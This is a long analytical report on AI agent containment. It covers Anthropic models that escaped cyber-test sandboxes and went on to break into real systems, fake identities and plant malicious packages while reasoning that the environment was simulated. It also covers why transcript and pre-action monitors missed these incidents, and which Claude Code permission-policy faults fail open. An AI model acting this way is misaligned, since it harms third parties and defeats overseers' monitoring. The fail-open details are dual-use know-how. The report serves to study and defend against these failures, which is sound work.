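Anthropic later tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, and Anthropic concludes that it would probably have missed the incident. The monitor had classed the activity as allowed because Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions.

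Hiding the reasoning from monitors would not always help. With the research model's transcript, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it, and the tool calls and results alone didn't trigger a flag. On these figures, a monitor that read each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, would have caught all three incidents, though probably with more false alarms. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports a similar warning from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Based on an incident of their own, AISI's researchers think mistaken reasoning can make harmful actions look harmless to any safety system that relies on reading it.

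Monitors that act before a tool call runs had mixed results too. In Claude Code's automatic approval mode, a classifier checks each proposed action. The classifier would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow. After the incidents, Anthropic built newer blocking monitors to catch sandbox escapes. These caught the behaviour reliably, which is encouraging, but Anthropic designed them with these failures in mind.

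A monitor needs a source of facts other than the model it monitors. A list of the outside hosts the machine had contacted would have contradicted Mythos 5's account, whatever the model wrote about them.

### Working out afterwards which runs had been online

Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and found three incidents the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs that Anthropic then believed could have given a model access to the internet. To save time, it relied on AI agents to search them.

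The review missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff noticed them in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Among them was the fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

The next search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, over 3,400 times as many as the previous one, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

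The scale of the search suggests that nobody had a reliable list of which runs had internet access. With such a list, Anthropic could have started with those runs. Instead it had to infer access from the transcripts, and that kind of review can easily miss an open connection that few runs used. The search is therefore better evidence about whether runs caused harm than about which runs had access. Copying the network setting from the test plan into each run's record would not have helped, because the plan was wrong. The record would have had to come from trying to connect to the internet when the run began.

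AISI found its own incident much faster. It was also testing Mythos 5, but had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed on 28 July that unusual data transfers were leaving its research systems. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) dates the start of the episode to 25 July, so the team found it through network records within three days.

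Irregular argues that monitoring such tests is hard because a hacking exercise fills its logs with attack activity, and because the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. This is a reasonable argument about judging a model's actions, but it is much weaker when the environment is supposed to be sealed. Any connection to an outside host is then a fault, which a monitor can report without judging whether the model's behaviour is suspicious. The difficulty returns when testers deliberately leave internet access on, as AISI did.

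### A fault in the setup or in the models

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (the models' disposition to act as their developers intend). Anthropic had told the models something false, and they had arguably drawn a reasonable conclusion. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own when it recognised a real company.

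By September, Anthropic still believed that properly isolated environments would have prevented the incidents, but it had also come to see two faults in the models' behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic also said that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the models believed, based only on what they had written.

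The change is based largely on resampling experiments, in which Anthropic cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen or written, and let the model continue from there many times.

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the connection was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but acted outside the sandbox about as often (roughly 45%) |
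| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | It acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% unedited |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
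| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | It stopped in 100% of replays, compared with 5.5% unedited |

The 5.5 per cent figure undercuts the optimism expressed in July. The research model stopped in the original run, but when Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from the moment of recognition, it usually carried on. A model with a low chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually, and Anthropic doesn't know whether this one would have.

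Opus 4.7's results are more useful to prompt writers. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to the model's behaviour, because it had already identified the company as real. Its behaviour depended on whether it judged that it had permission, and it almost never raised the question of permission unprompted.

These percentages are not fully reliable. Each replay starts partway through a run, so the model may be continuing conduct already in the transcript. In the longer replays, another model makes up the tool results, and models also graded many of the outcomes. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. It also used tools that interpret a model's internal activity. These gave weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

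Anthropic also built simulated exercises that did not start from another model's bad behaviour and could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. In 82 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs, respectively.

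Anthropic warns against reading these figures as rates for ordinary use. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions occur together in practice. The newer models acted harmfully only when they had written that the environment was fake, and in these tests they were right. Treating a simulation as permission is still troubling, because the original incidents show that a model can wrongly believe it is in one. The gap between Mythos 5 and its successors is probably real, since it also appeared in most of the replays, but the tests can't establish how safe the newer models are.

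The two readings are compatible, since closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents, while the models' conduct determined how far each one went. Most of the evidence for both comes from the companies that made the original mistake, and their accounts don't fully agree. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of the three incidents in its July report. Woodward, a critic quoted in The Record, complains that outsiders can't check anything in Irregular's post. Anthropic has at least published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, one of the seven involved.

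METR's investigation should provide an independent account. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the investigation has an initial term of eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and that METR has access to other transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR thinks such an inquiry should establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether the cause lies in its training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had not published findings on the four incidents by early December 2026. Its 5 November report on Anthropic was a separate piece of work about AI's role in the company's research, according to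 The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### How to describe an environment to an agent

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out new rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic also follows these rules. By default, a cyber evaluation must run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and someone must verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also first have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. During the evaluation, a monitor given the scope of the exercise should check the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and end the run if the model exceeds that scope.

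Testers must also confirm that each exercise is solvable, because models with an impossible task tend to look for solutions elsewhere. A check at the start would not have been enough in two of the four incidents, because the research model's target shut down after working for 24 hours and Opus 4.6 disabled its own target partway through. A working way to give up would have handled both cases. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for ending an impossible task and a promise of no penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was down.

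The last rule is that every prompt should state which targets, actions and networks are in scope, and should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

Telling a model that it has no internet access works as well as telling it not to use the internet, as long as the network is closed. If someone leaves the network open, the claim becomes false, and a model that keeps believing it has to conclude that the websites it can see aren't really the internet. It will then treat each new sign of a connection as further evidence of an elaborate simulation. The instruction can't become false in this way because it makes no prediction about what the model will find. A model that finds a working connection has still been told not to use it. A monitor can also check the network log for violations of the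 instruction without first working out what the model believed.

The rewording protects against errors in the setup, but it doesn't enforce anything. A model could still decide that the instruction doesn't apply because a simulated internet isn't "the internet". In Anthropic's tests of biased reasoning, models reframed explicit prohibitions this way. A more robust instruction would put any system not on the list out of bounds, whether or not it seems real. This suggestion is an inference from the replays, in which Opus 4.7 responded to questions of permission but not to evidence that the systems were real.

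Instructions also become less effective as the model takes more turns. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90 per cent of replays, compared with 40 per cent when three of its own turns came in between. An instruction at the top of a prompt may be thousands of turns old by the time it matters, so a harness might work better if it repeated the limits throughout a long run, or whenever the model first contacts a new host.

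AISI's incident shows that even accurate information can do little to stop a model that has already begun to act. AISI had not told its agents what they were forbidden to do online, Out-Law reports, and Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI later reran the situation and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often acknowledged the harm and continued. In Anthropic's own replays of the incident, according to Infobae, Mythos 5 abandoned the attack once it was under way in 2 per cent of cases, and in only 5 per cent after seeing explicit evidence that the developers were real. A warning placed before the attack cut the share of replays in which it began from 83 to 13 per cent. The 13 per cent figure is less certain,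 because Kumari attributes a range of 0 to 13 per cent to three other models instead. The outright statement in the table above may have worked so much better because Anthropic inserted it before the model had published anything.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported milder cases from evaluations in which models could use the web. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before doing so. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* says the company has also restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

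### What applies to customers' agents

Anthropic's rules for testers don't cover customers who use models with the normal safeguards. In the four incidents, someone had switched off the cyber safeguards and told the model to break into a computer, a combination most businesses will never create. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

Some of the evidence comes from outside hacking exercises, including Haiku 4.5's form. Anthropic also gave its models simulated jobs in software engineering, data work and system operations that they couldn't finish without probing or crossing the boundary of a sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted to cross it in about 60 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Checking an environment before relying on it is worthwhile however the model behaves, because a faulty script can also use an open connection.

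The advice about wording is more of an extrapolation. Customers often describe environments to their agents with sentences such as "You are connected to the staging database" or "Your access is read-only". Either can be false, as PocketOS's belief about its token was. An agent that relies on the first sentence might delete a production table by mistake. The instruction "Change only the staging database, and stop if you find that you can reach production" would still make sense if the customer were wrong about the configuration. Anthropic's assessment doesn't directly compare claims with instructions, even in hacking exercises, so the size of the benefit is unknown, but the change takes only one sentence.

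## Restrictions that do not take effect, and tests that reveal it

A customer who tells an agent "Your access is read-only" may be relying on a rule written to block changes. Even a correct rule works only if the harness finds the file that contains it, parses the file, keeps the rule when combining that file with others, and matches the rule to the right tool calls. Anthropic documents what happens in Claude Code when these steps fail.

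### How a rule reaches a tool call

When a session starts, Claude Code looks for managed settings, the policy an organisation imposes on its developers. The policy can come from Anthropic's admin console, the device-management software on company laptops, or a file on the machine. By default, Claude Code checks these sources in that order and uses the first one that contains any policy setting. It ignores the others, except for a short list of settings that it reads from every source. According to Anthropic, it shows no warning about the sources it skips.

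Suppose a company keeps its deny rules in a file on every laptop, and an administrator later uses the console to set how long Claude Code keeps old session records. The console now contains a policy setting, so Claude Code stops applying the file, including the deny rules, even though nobody has deleted or edited them. The status command lists the skipped file, and since version 2.1.242 an organisation can choose to merge its policy sources instead.

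Claude Code adds the permission rules from the developer's and the team's files to the organisation's rules, unless the organisation allows only its own. It checks deny rules first and applies the first rule that matches, so a specific allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) gives the example of a rule that denies every command of Amazon's cloud tool, which also blocks the one harmless listing command that an allow rule names. According to Soldani, however, on an individual account with no managed settings, a mod (an add-on that runs inside Claude Code) can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

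A session can also begin before its policy arrives. Claude Code fetches console policies over the network and, as Soldani explains, usually starts the session without waiting for them, although a copy saved from an earlier session may apply in the meantime. If the session reaches the model through another cloud provider, Claude Code never fetches the console policy. An organisation can make Claude Code wait for the policy and exit if the fetch fails, but then a network fault stops everyone's work.

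### When the policy itself is broken

When a control breaks, it fails open if it lets everything through and fails closed if it blocks everything. Claude Code fails open on some faults and closed on others. In the table, the entries on tool servers come from Soldani's handbook and the rest from Anthropic's current documentation.

| Fault | What Claude Code does | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| The managed policy file is not valid JSON, the text format that settings files use | Starts no session, even if another source holds a valid policy | Closed |
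| The operating system denies access to the policy file, and no other managed source supplies a policy | Starts every session without the policy | Open |
| A disk error prevents reading, and no other managed source supplies a policy | Ends every session at startup | Closed |
| One permission rule in the policy is malformed | Skips that rule with a warning and applies the rest | Open for that rule |
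| The policy's whole list of denied calls is unreadable | Also withholds the policy's allow rules | Partly closed |
| The list of forbidden tool servers is wholly invalid | Drops the list and blocks no server | Open |
| The list of permitted tool servers is wholly invalid | Admits no server that a user adds | Closed |
| A developer's or team's own settings file is not valid JSON | Skips the file, without a dialog in unattended runs | Open |

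An administrator can accidentally cause the second fault by restricting access to the policy file so that developers can't tamper with it. Claude Code runs under the developer's account, so the restriction may also stop it from reading the file. Every session then works normally but without the policy, and the only signs are a line in the output of each of two diagnostic commands and, in unattended runs, an error message.

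When Claude Code can't read the list of denied calls, it withholds the allow rules so that permissions never apply without the restrictions written beside them. This doesn't restore the restrictions, so the system doesn't really fail closed. A call that the list used to deny now depends on the approval mode. A person may get a prompt and approve it, and in the mode that skips prompts, the call would probably run.

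An invalid list of forbidden servers blocks nothing. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that the safe alternative, denying every server, would block servers the policy never named. Soldani recommends writing a control as a list of what is permitted if it must still work despite a typing error. The drawback is that someone has to maintain the list and approve each new tool.

This advice is easy to get wrong. The sample policy in the first edition of Soldani's own handbook turned on the setting that limits agents to approved tool servers, but it included no list of approved servers. Claude Code treats an invalid list as empty, but if the list is missing, it allows every server that isn't on a deny list. The sample policy therefore didn't limit agents to approved servers, and Soldani corrected it in November 2026.

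The same broken file can also have opposite effects on two machines running different versions of Claude Code. According to Anthropic's earlier documentation, Claude Code took no settings from a malformed policy file and continued the session without it. Soldani dates the change to version 2.1.259. An organisation can require a minimum version, but Claude Code ignores that setting if it is invalid, so that a bad policy can't prevent the program from starting. A typing error in that setting could therefore leave old versions running, with their looser handling of other errors.

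### Rules that only the model reads

Many restrictions are never written as rules that a harness can load. Claude Code also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that a team writes in ordinary prose. Like the system prompt, this file influences the model but doesn't bind the harness. If a developer writes "Never run this command" there without a matching deny rule, no error message warns that the instruction isn't enforced. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, calls the file a "write-only channel" for this reason.

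Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and extracted 4,661 passages containing words such as "must" and "never". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and matched 144 of those (16.6 per cent) to a built-in Claude Code control. Two security practitioners then labelled 180 passages without seeing the model's output. After they settled their disagreements, the estimated share with a matching control was 4.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.7).

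Most of the gap between these figures comes from different definitions of a match. An instruction not to run a named command corresponds exactly to a deny rule. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no equivalent, because permission rules match commands and paths and can't inspect what a commit contains. An instruction to publish a package only when cutting a release falls between the two. The harness can't detect whether a release is under way, but it can prompt a person every time. The strict standard counts this as no match, although many teams would be content with the prompt. One practitioner's looser labelling gave 14.3 per cent.

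Yan measured whether a control exists, so the remaining rules aren't all unprotected. A team may scan commits for secrets with a separate program. It may also have failed to switch on a control that exists. The search words matched only about two-thirds of the security rules in a sample of files that a practitioner read in full, and the files came mostly from new and little-known projects. On a second collection of files, the model's figure was 25.1 per cent. The exact share is uncertain, but rules with a matching control were a minority in every count.

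### Four agents, one rules file and a misplaced gate

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested how much a prose file restrains a coding agent. The agents were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. They did programming tasks in small repositories under three conditions: no file, a 278-word rules file, and a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri turned off the agents' permission prompts to measure the file's effect alone.

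On ordinary tasks, only Codex's score changed much when the rules file was added. It fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent on hidden tests, while the other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. The file said that any operation that might be retried, such as a payment, must require a key that lets the server recognise duplicates. Codex added this requirement to operations for which the tasks hadn't asked for it, and the hidden tests never sent a key. Its reading was defensible, because the file also told agents to resolve ambiguities in the strictest way, but the other three interpreted the requirement more loosely.

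Three of the agents also faced four boundary tests. In one, a service rejected their request, but a forbidden route would have worked. In the others, they could take a destructive shortcut, follow a planted instruction to send a token elsewhere, or install an invented package strongly recommended in a file. For every test except the package one, Dhuri built a gate, a filter that sat in front of a mock service and blocked listed requests without using a model.

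Agents made a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked every request. In the neutral-file condition, which had no gate, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. The rules file may have had some influence. Without it, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository in all five runs. With it, OpenCode tried to use a found token once, and the gate blocked the attempt. Five runs are too few to settle whether the file made the difference.

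The most important comparison never took place. Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate, but the script ran them only with the gate on. The neutral-file condition ran with the gate off, as planned. The experiment therefore did not measure how often agents would cross a boundary when only the rules file restricted them.

The gate was a hidden state to anyone reading the scores. The scoring program counted crossings from the service's request log. Blocked requests never reached that log, so a run in which the agent tried to cross looked the same as one in which it never tried. Each run's record included a copy of the gate's own log, but the scoring program didn't count those entries. Dhuri wrote the script on 21 October and noted on three successive days that it matched the plan, then found the error while reading the gate logs on 12 November,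 more than two weeks after the runs had ended. In three OpenCode runs, the agent had listed the processes on its machine, and the listings showed that a gate was on.

Two other settings differed from the plan. Codex ran a newer model than the one Dhuri had registered, because the launch command didn't name a model. Dhuri's harness also left four vendors' API keys where every agent could read them. One run printed all four keys, though no agent used another vendor's key. Dhuri reports these mistakes in a table of departures from the plan.

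Dhuri advises using a rules file to tell an agent what the team wants and a gate to enforce boundaries. However, a gate stops only the requests that somebody listed, and many prose rules are hard to turn into a list. Dhuri cites ContextCov, which converts some of them into checks outside the model. It reached 88.3 per cent compliance, compared with 67.0 per cent for the same rules in the prompt alone. At that rate, rules are still broken more than one time in ten, so they shouldn't be the only protection for a production database.

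### What each kind of test can prove

A script that sent one forbidden request in each condition and compared the replies with the plan would have exposed the misplaced gate before the first run. The gate's refusal would have been easy to recognize because it included the gate's name.

A successful probe proves that a path is open, but a refused one proves much less. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, describes a research project at the University of Iowa that runs a coding agent on fluid-flow simulation software. Some of the software's files contain unpublished or licensed models, which the compiler must read but the agent must not. In July 2026, two different commands that tried to read a decoy file were both refused. Roy treats this as evidence about those two commands only. The harness's permission rules and its sandbox cover different operations, so a refusal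 by one doesn't establish that the other would also block access to the file.

The tester also needs to know why a request was refused. If a write fails because the database is down, the tester has learned nothing about the token. A sound probe therefore includes a permitted action by the same route, to show that the route works, and records which control refused the forbidden one. The tester also has to make sure that the forbidden request is sent. Claude Code and Codex made no forbidden request in their 60 runs behind Dhuri's gate, so those runs are evidence of how the agents behave but did not test the gate. A script can test a network block directly, but a call meant to test one of the harness's own rules has to go through the harness.

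Automated policy analysis examines many requests at once. A program treats the rules as sets. Let *D*, *K* and *A* be the sets of calls that the deny, ask and allow rules match, and let *F* be the calls that the organisation wants to prevent. Under Claude Code's order of evaluation, an allow rule lets a call run without consent only if no deny or ask rule matches it. The program therefore looks for a call in

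*F* ∩ (*A* \ (*D* ∪ *K*)).

If it finds a call in *F* that the rules allow, someone can try that call as a probe. It may instead prove that no allow rule permits any call in *F*, including calls that nobody thought to test. *F* is difficult to define because rules match the text of a command, whereas organisations care about its effects, and a permitted program can have effects that aren't apparent from its name. The proof also covers only the rules supplied, so it would still hold if Claude Code had failed to load the policy file.

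Even a crude analysis can find errors that people miss. Roy kept a deny list for two protected targets, a directory and a single file. Over five weeks it grew from 14 rules to 586, too many to check by eye. The script that generated the rules had a separate list of commands for each target, and the lists no longer matched, so the rules blocked fifteen commands for the directory but still allowed them for the file. Comparing the two lists would have revealed this at once. Roy now generates all the rules from one inventory of protected targets, which prevents such mismatches.

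The third method is to compare the declared settings with those the harness has loaded. In Claude Code, the status command shows which managed source is in use and which were skipped, and `claude doctor` lists the entries Claude Code dropped. A scheduled job could collect both outputs from every machine and raise an alert when they differ from what the administrator deployed. This would catch a skipped policy file, which an analysis of the rules would miss. It wouldn't catch a mistaken declaration, such as PocketOS's belief that its token managed only domains, and it can't show that a correctly loaded block works.

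### Why a test at noon may not hold at one o'clock

All three methods show the system's state only at the time of the test. According to Anthropic, Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits to sessions already running. If a developer answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again" after a test, a command that needed consent during the test can then run without it.

Policy changes also take time to reach running sessions. According to Anthropic's earlier page, these sessions check for a new console policy every hour and for a new device-management policy every 30 minutes. An administrator who tests a console policy five minutes after changing it may still be testing the old one, and a mistake in the new policy may not take effect for up to an hour. The software also changes. Claude Code went from version 2.1.241 to 2.1.322 in the 81 days between the two editions of Soldani's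 handbook.

Operators can test restrictions at the start of every run, as Anthropic now requires for its hacking evaluations, and again whenever a setting changes. Claude Code can run a script each time it detects a change to a settings file, and that script could repeat the probes. It doesn't do this for policies set through the console or device management, so probes for those need to run on a timer. If probes run once an hour and a path opens at a random moment, it stays open for half an hour on average before the next probe finds it, whereas PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Frequent testing shortens the exposure, but only a block that works when the call is made prevents the damage.

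### Waiting compared with probing

The alternative to probing is to let the agent work and watch for signs of an open path. Suppose the path shows itself in a fraction *p* of runs, independently each time. The chance that *n* runs show nothing is

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If *p* were 1 in 2,000, the chance of seeing no sign in 500 runs would be 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or 78 per cent. If the monitor read only a random 5 per cent of the transcripts, the chance of noticing the path in any given run would fall to 1 in 40,000, and the chance of seeing no sign in 500 runs would rise to 99 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one sign, the monitor would need about 6,000 runs if it read every transcript and about 120,000 if it read 5 per cent of them. A tester could find the same path in seconds with a single connection attempt.

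If 500 runs are read in full and none shows a sign, that rules out only values of *p* above roughly 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Smaller experiments rule out less. Dhuri found no crossings in 15 runs, but the confidence interval still extended to 20 per cent.

The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same, which is doubtful for agents. The models in Anthropic's hacking exercises often looked for internet access after getting stuck on their targets. A clean record on easy tasks may therefore be weak evidence about hard ones. A monitor that can't read every run would do better to pick those in which the agent met errors or refusals than to sample at random.

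Probing tests only the paths that testers think to try. An attempt to reach one outside host can fail while another host is open, and an agent under pressure may try things that no tester listed. Probes are better for checking a specific restriction, but reading transcripts is still useful for finding restrictions that nobody knew were missing.

### What a record of refusals shows

A refusal during ordinary work shows, without a deliberate test, that some rule was loaded and matched a call at that moment. Roy searched the project's transcripts for the message that Claude Code writes when it refuses a command and found 64 denials between the second week of June and the end of July 2026.

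| Reason for the denial | Number |
|---|---|
| The command went outside the area where the agent could work | 28 |
| The command included a destructive operation | 26 |
| Someone was deliberately testing a boundary | 5 |
| The command named a protected file or directory | 4 |
| Other | 1 |

Few of the 64 denials look like an agent misbehaving. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands together and only one broke a rule, but the harness refused the whole chain. In a typical case, the agent tried to delete the old build folder, configure the software and compile it. The deletion triggered the refusal, which also blocked the two harmless steps. A dashboard that counted denials as attempted violations would have badly misrepresented this project.

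The record covers only refused commands, so it omits refusals from the agent's built-in file-reading tool. The count of four for protected targets is a minimum, because Roy gave each denial only one label and assigned the protected-target label last. Above all, a denial log can't include forbidden actions that succeeded because no rule covered them. It also lacks the number of commands that went through, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of attempts.

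When a rule produces no denials for a while, the agent may have stopped trying the blocked action, or the rule may have stopped working. A lack of denials is stronger evidence of failure when the rule usually denies actions often. Roy's 26 denials for destructive operations average about 3.7 a week. If they arrived independently at a steady rate, a working rule would go a week without a denial only about 2 per cent of the time, so such a week would be a good reason to check whether the rule is still loaded. The four denials for protected targets average 0.6 a week, and under the same assumption a working rule would produce none in 56 per cent of weeks. These percentages are only illustrations, because Roy warns that the counts don't support a rate, and retried commands make denials cluster. Still, the rules that guarded the most valuable files were among those with the fewest denials, so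 a team would have to send a probe to find out whether they still work.

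## Unseen changes to defaults, prompts and memory made by the provider

A team can test its own deny rules, but an agent's work also depends on settings the provider controls. The provider can change how much reasoning the model does by default, the wording of the system prompt, how much of the earlier conversation the model receives, and which server or model handles a request. The product and model names stay the same when these settings change. The changes affect how well the agent uses its existing permissions but don't give it new ones.

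### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many Claude Code users complained that the agent had become worse at programming. The main account is Anthropic's 23 April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It covers three changes, which also affected two related Anthropic products, the Agent SDK and Cowork.

| Change | In force | Models affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
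| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Anthropic restored high effort, and set Opus 4.7 higher still |
| Old reasoning cleared from resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Version 2.1.101 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Version 2.1.116 |

Anthropic announced that it was lowering the default effort level for Opus 4.6 from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and in internal tests medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. A dialog in the product explained the new default, and according to Fortune (2026), a spokesperson said publicly that the changelog also listed it. Some users still missed it. One replied to a post by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team that they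 had learned of the change only after the agent's work got much worse, and had lost about a day fixing the problems. Anthropic added startup notices and a selector that showed the effort level, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic now says the change was the wrong trade-off.

The change to old reasoning contained a bug that Anthropic didn't know about. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning on every turn, so that the reasons for its edits stay in context. Anthropic also caches recent input to make the next request cheaper, but the cache drops a conversation after a period of inactivity. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, to shorten a conversation that the servers would have to reprocess anyway. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn of that session. If the user sent a message while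 the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared.

As the model continued working, it had less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The repeated clearing also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out too quickly. The bug therefore affected the usage figures, but the effect looked like a billing problem.

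The prompt change was a single instruction meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Combined with other prompt changes, it made the agent's code worse.

### Why Anthropic's own checks missed them

The context bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that started a fresh session wouldn't trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One, run only inside Anthropic, concerned how its servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff didn't see it even when they tested the public version. Finding the cause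 took more than a week.

Anthropic later had its code-review tool re-examine the faulty changes. The tool found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant repositories, but not when it ran on Opus 4.6. The bug involved Claude Code, the API and the reasoning feature together, so a reviewer with only one repository would have lacked part of the evidence. The result is modest because Anthropic already knew the code contained a bug, and the postmortem gives no false-alarm rate.

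Anthropic tested the length limits for several weeks and saw no decline in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation then showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

User reports were also hard to interpret because each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

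### An audit from one user's logs

The most detailed outside evidence came from *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, for which benvanik (2026) had Claude analyse 6,852 session files from his own Claude Code logs. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* attributes the complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page to Stella Laurenzo, AMD's senior director of AI. The logs run from 30 January to 1 April and contain 234,760 tool calls. Between the first two weeks and mid-March, the number of files the agent read for each edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and the share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6 to 34 per cent.

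The audit also estimated how much the model was reasoning after Claude Code stopped showing the text. Each block of reasoning carries a signature, and in 7,146 blocks where the text was also available, the signature closely tracked the length of the text (correlation 0.97). By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February.

The postmortem supports the audit's broad claim that something went wrong in March, and Anthropic agrees that more reasoning generally produces better work. But most of the decline in the logs came too early for any of the three changes to explain it. The agent was already down to 2.8 reads per edit in the week of 16 February, compared with 2.5 in the week of the effort change. Estimated reasoning length rose only slightly when the default changed, from 560 characters in the first days of March to about 600 after 12 March. The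 context bug overlapped only the last week of the data, and the length limits came later.

Cherny offered a different explanation for February. With the launch of Opus 4.6, which he dates to 9 February, Claude Code began letting the model set the length of its own reasoning. The audit's baseline for reasoning length ends on 8 February, so the comparison may partly be between two models. The postmortem doesn't list this change as a fault.

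The postmortem doesn't support two of the audit's other claims. The audit linked the decline to hiding the model's reasoning, but Cherny replied that this affected only what users saw. The audit also suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. Anthropic denies ever deliberately degrading its models, and the logs are weak evidence against rationing because, after 8 March, estimated reasoning was shorter outside working hours than during them.

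The audit's logs also come from only one user, most of the January records were lost, and the user went from running at most three sessions at once to ten or more during the same weeks. A script that caught the agent trying to stop early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user seems to have written it only after the problem appeared. The audit is good evidence that this user's agents behaved differently, but much weaker evidence of why.

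### Two cases from 2025

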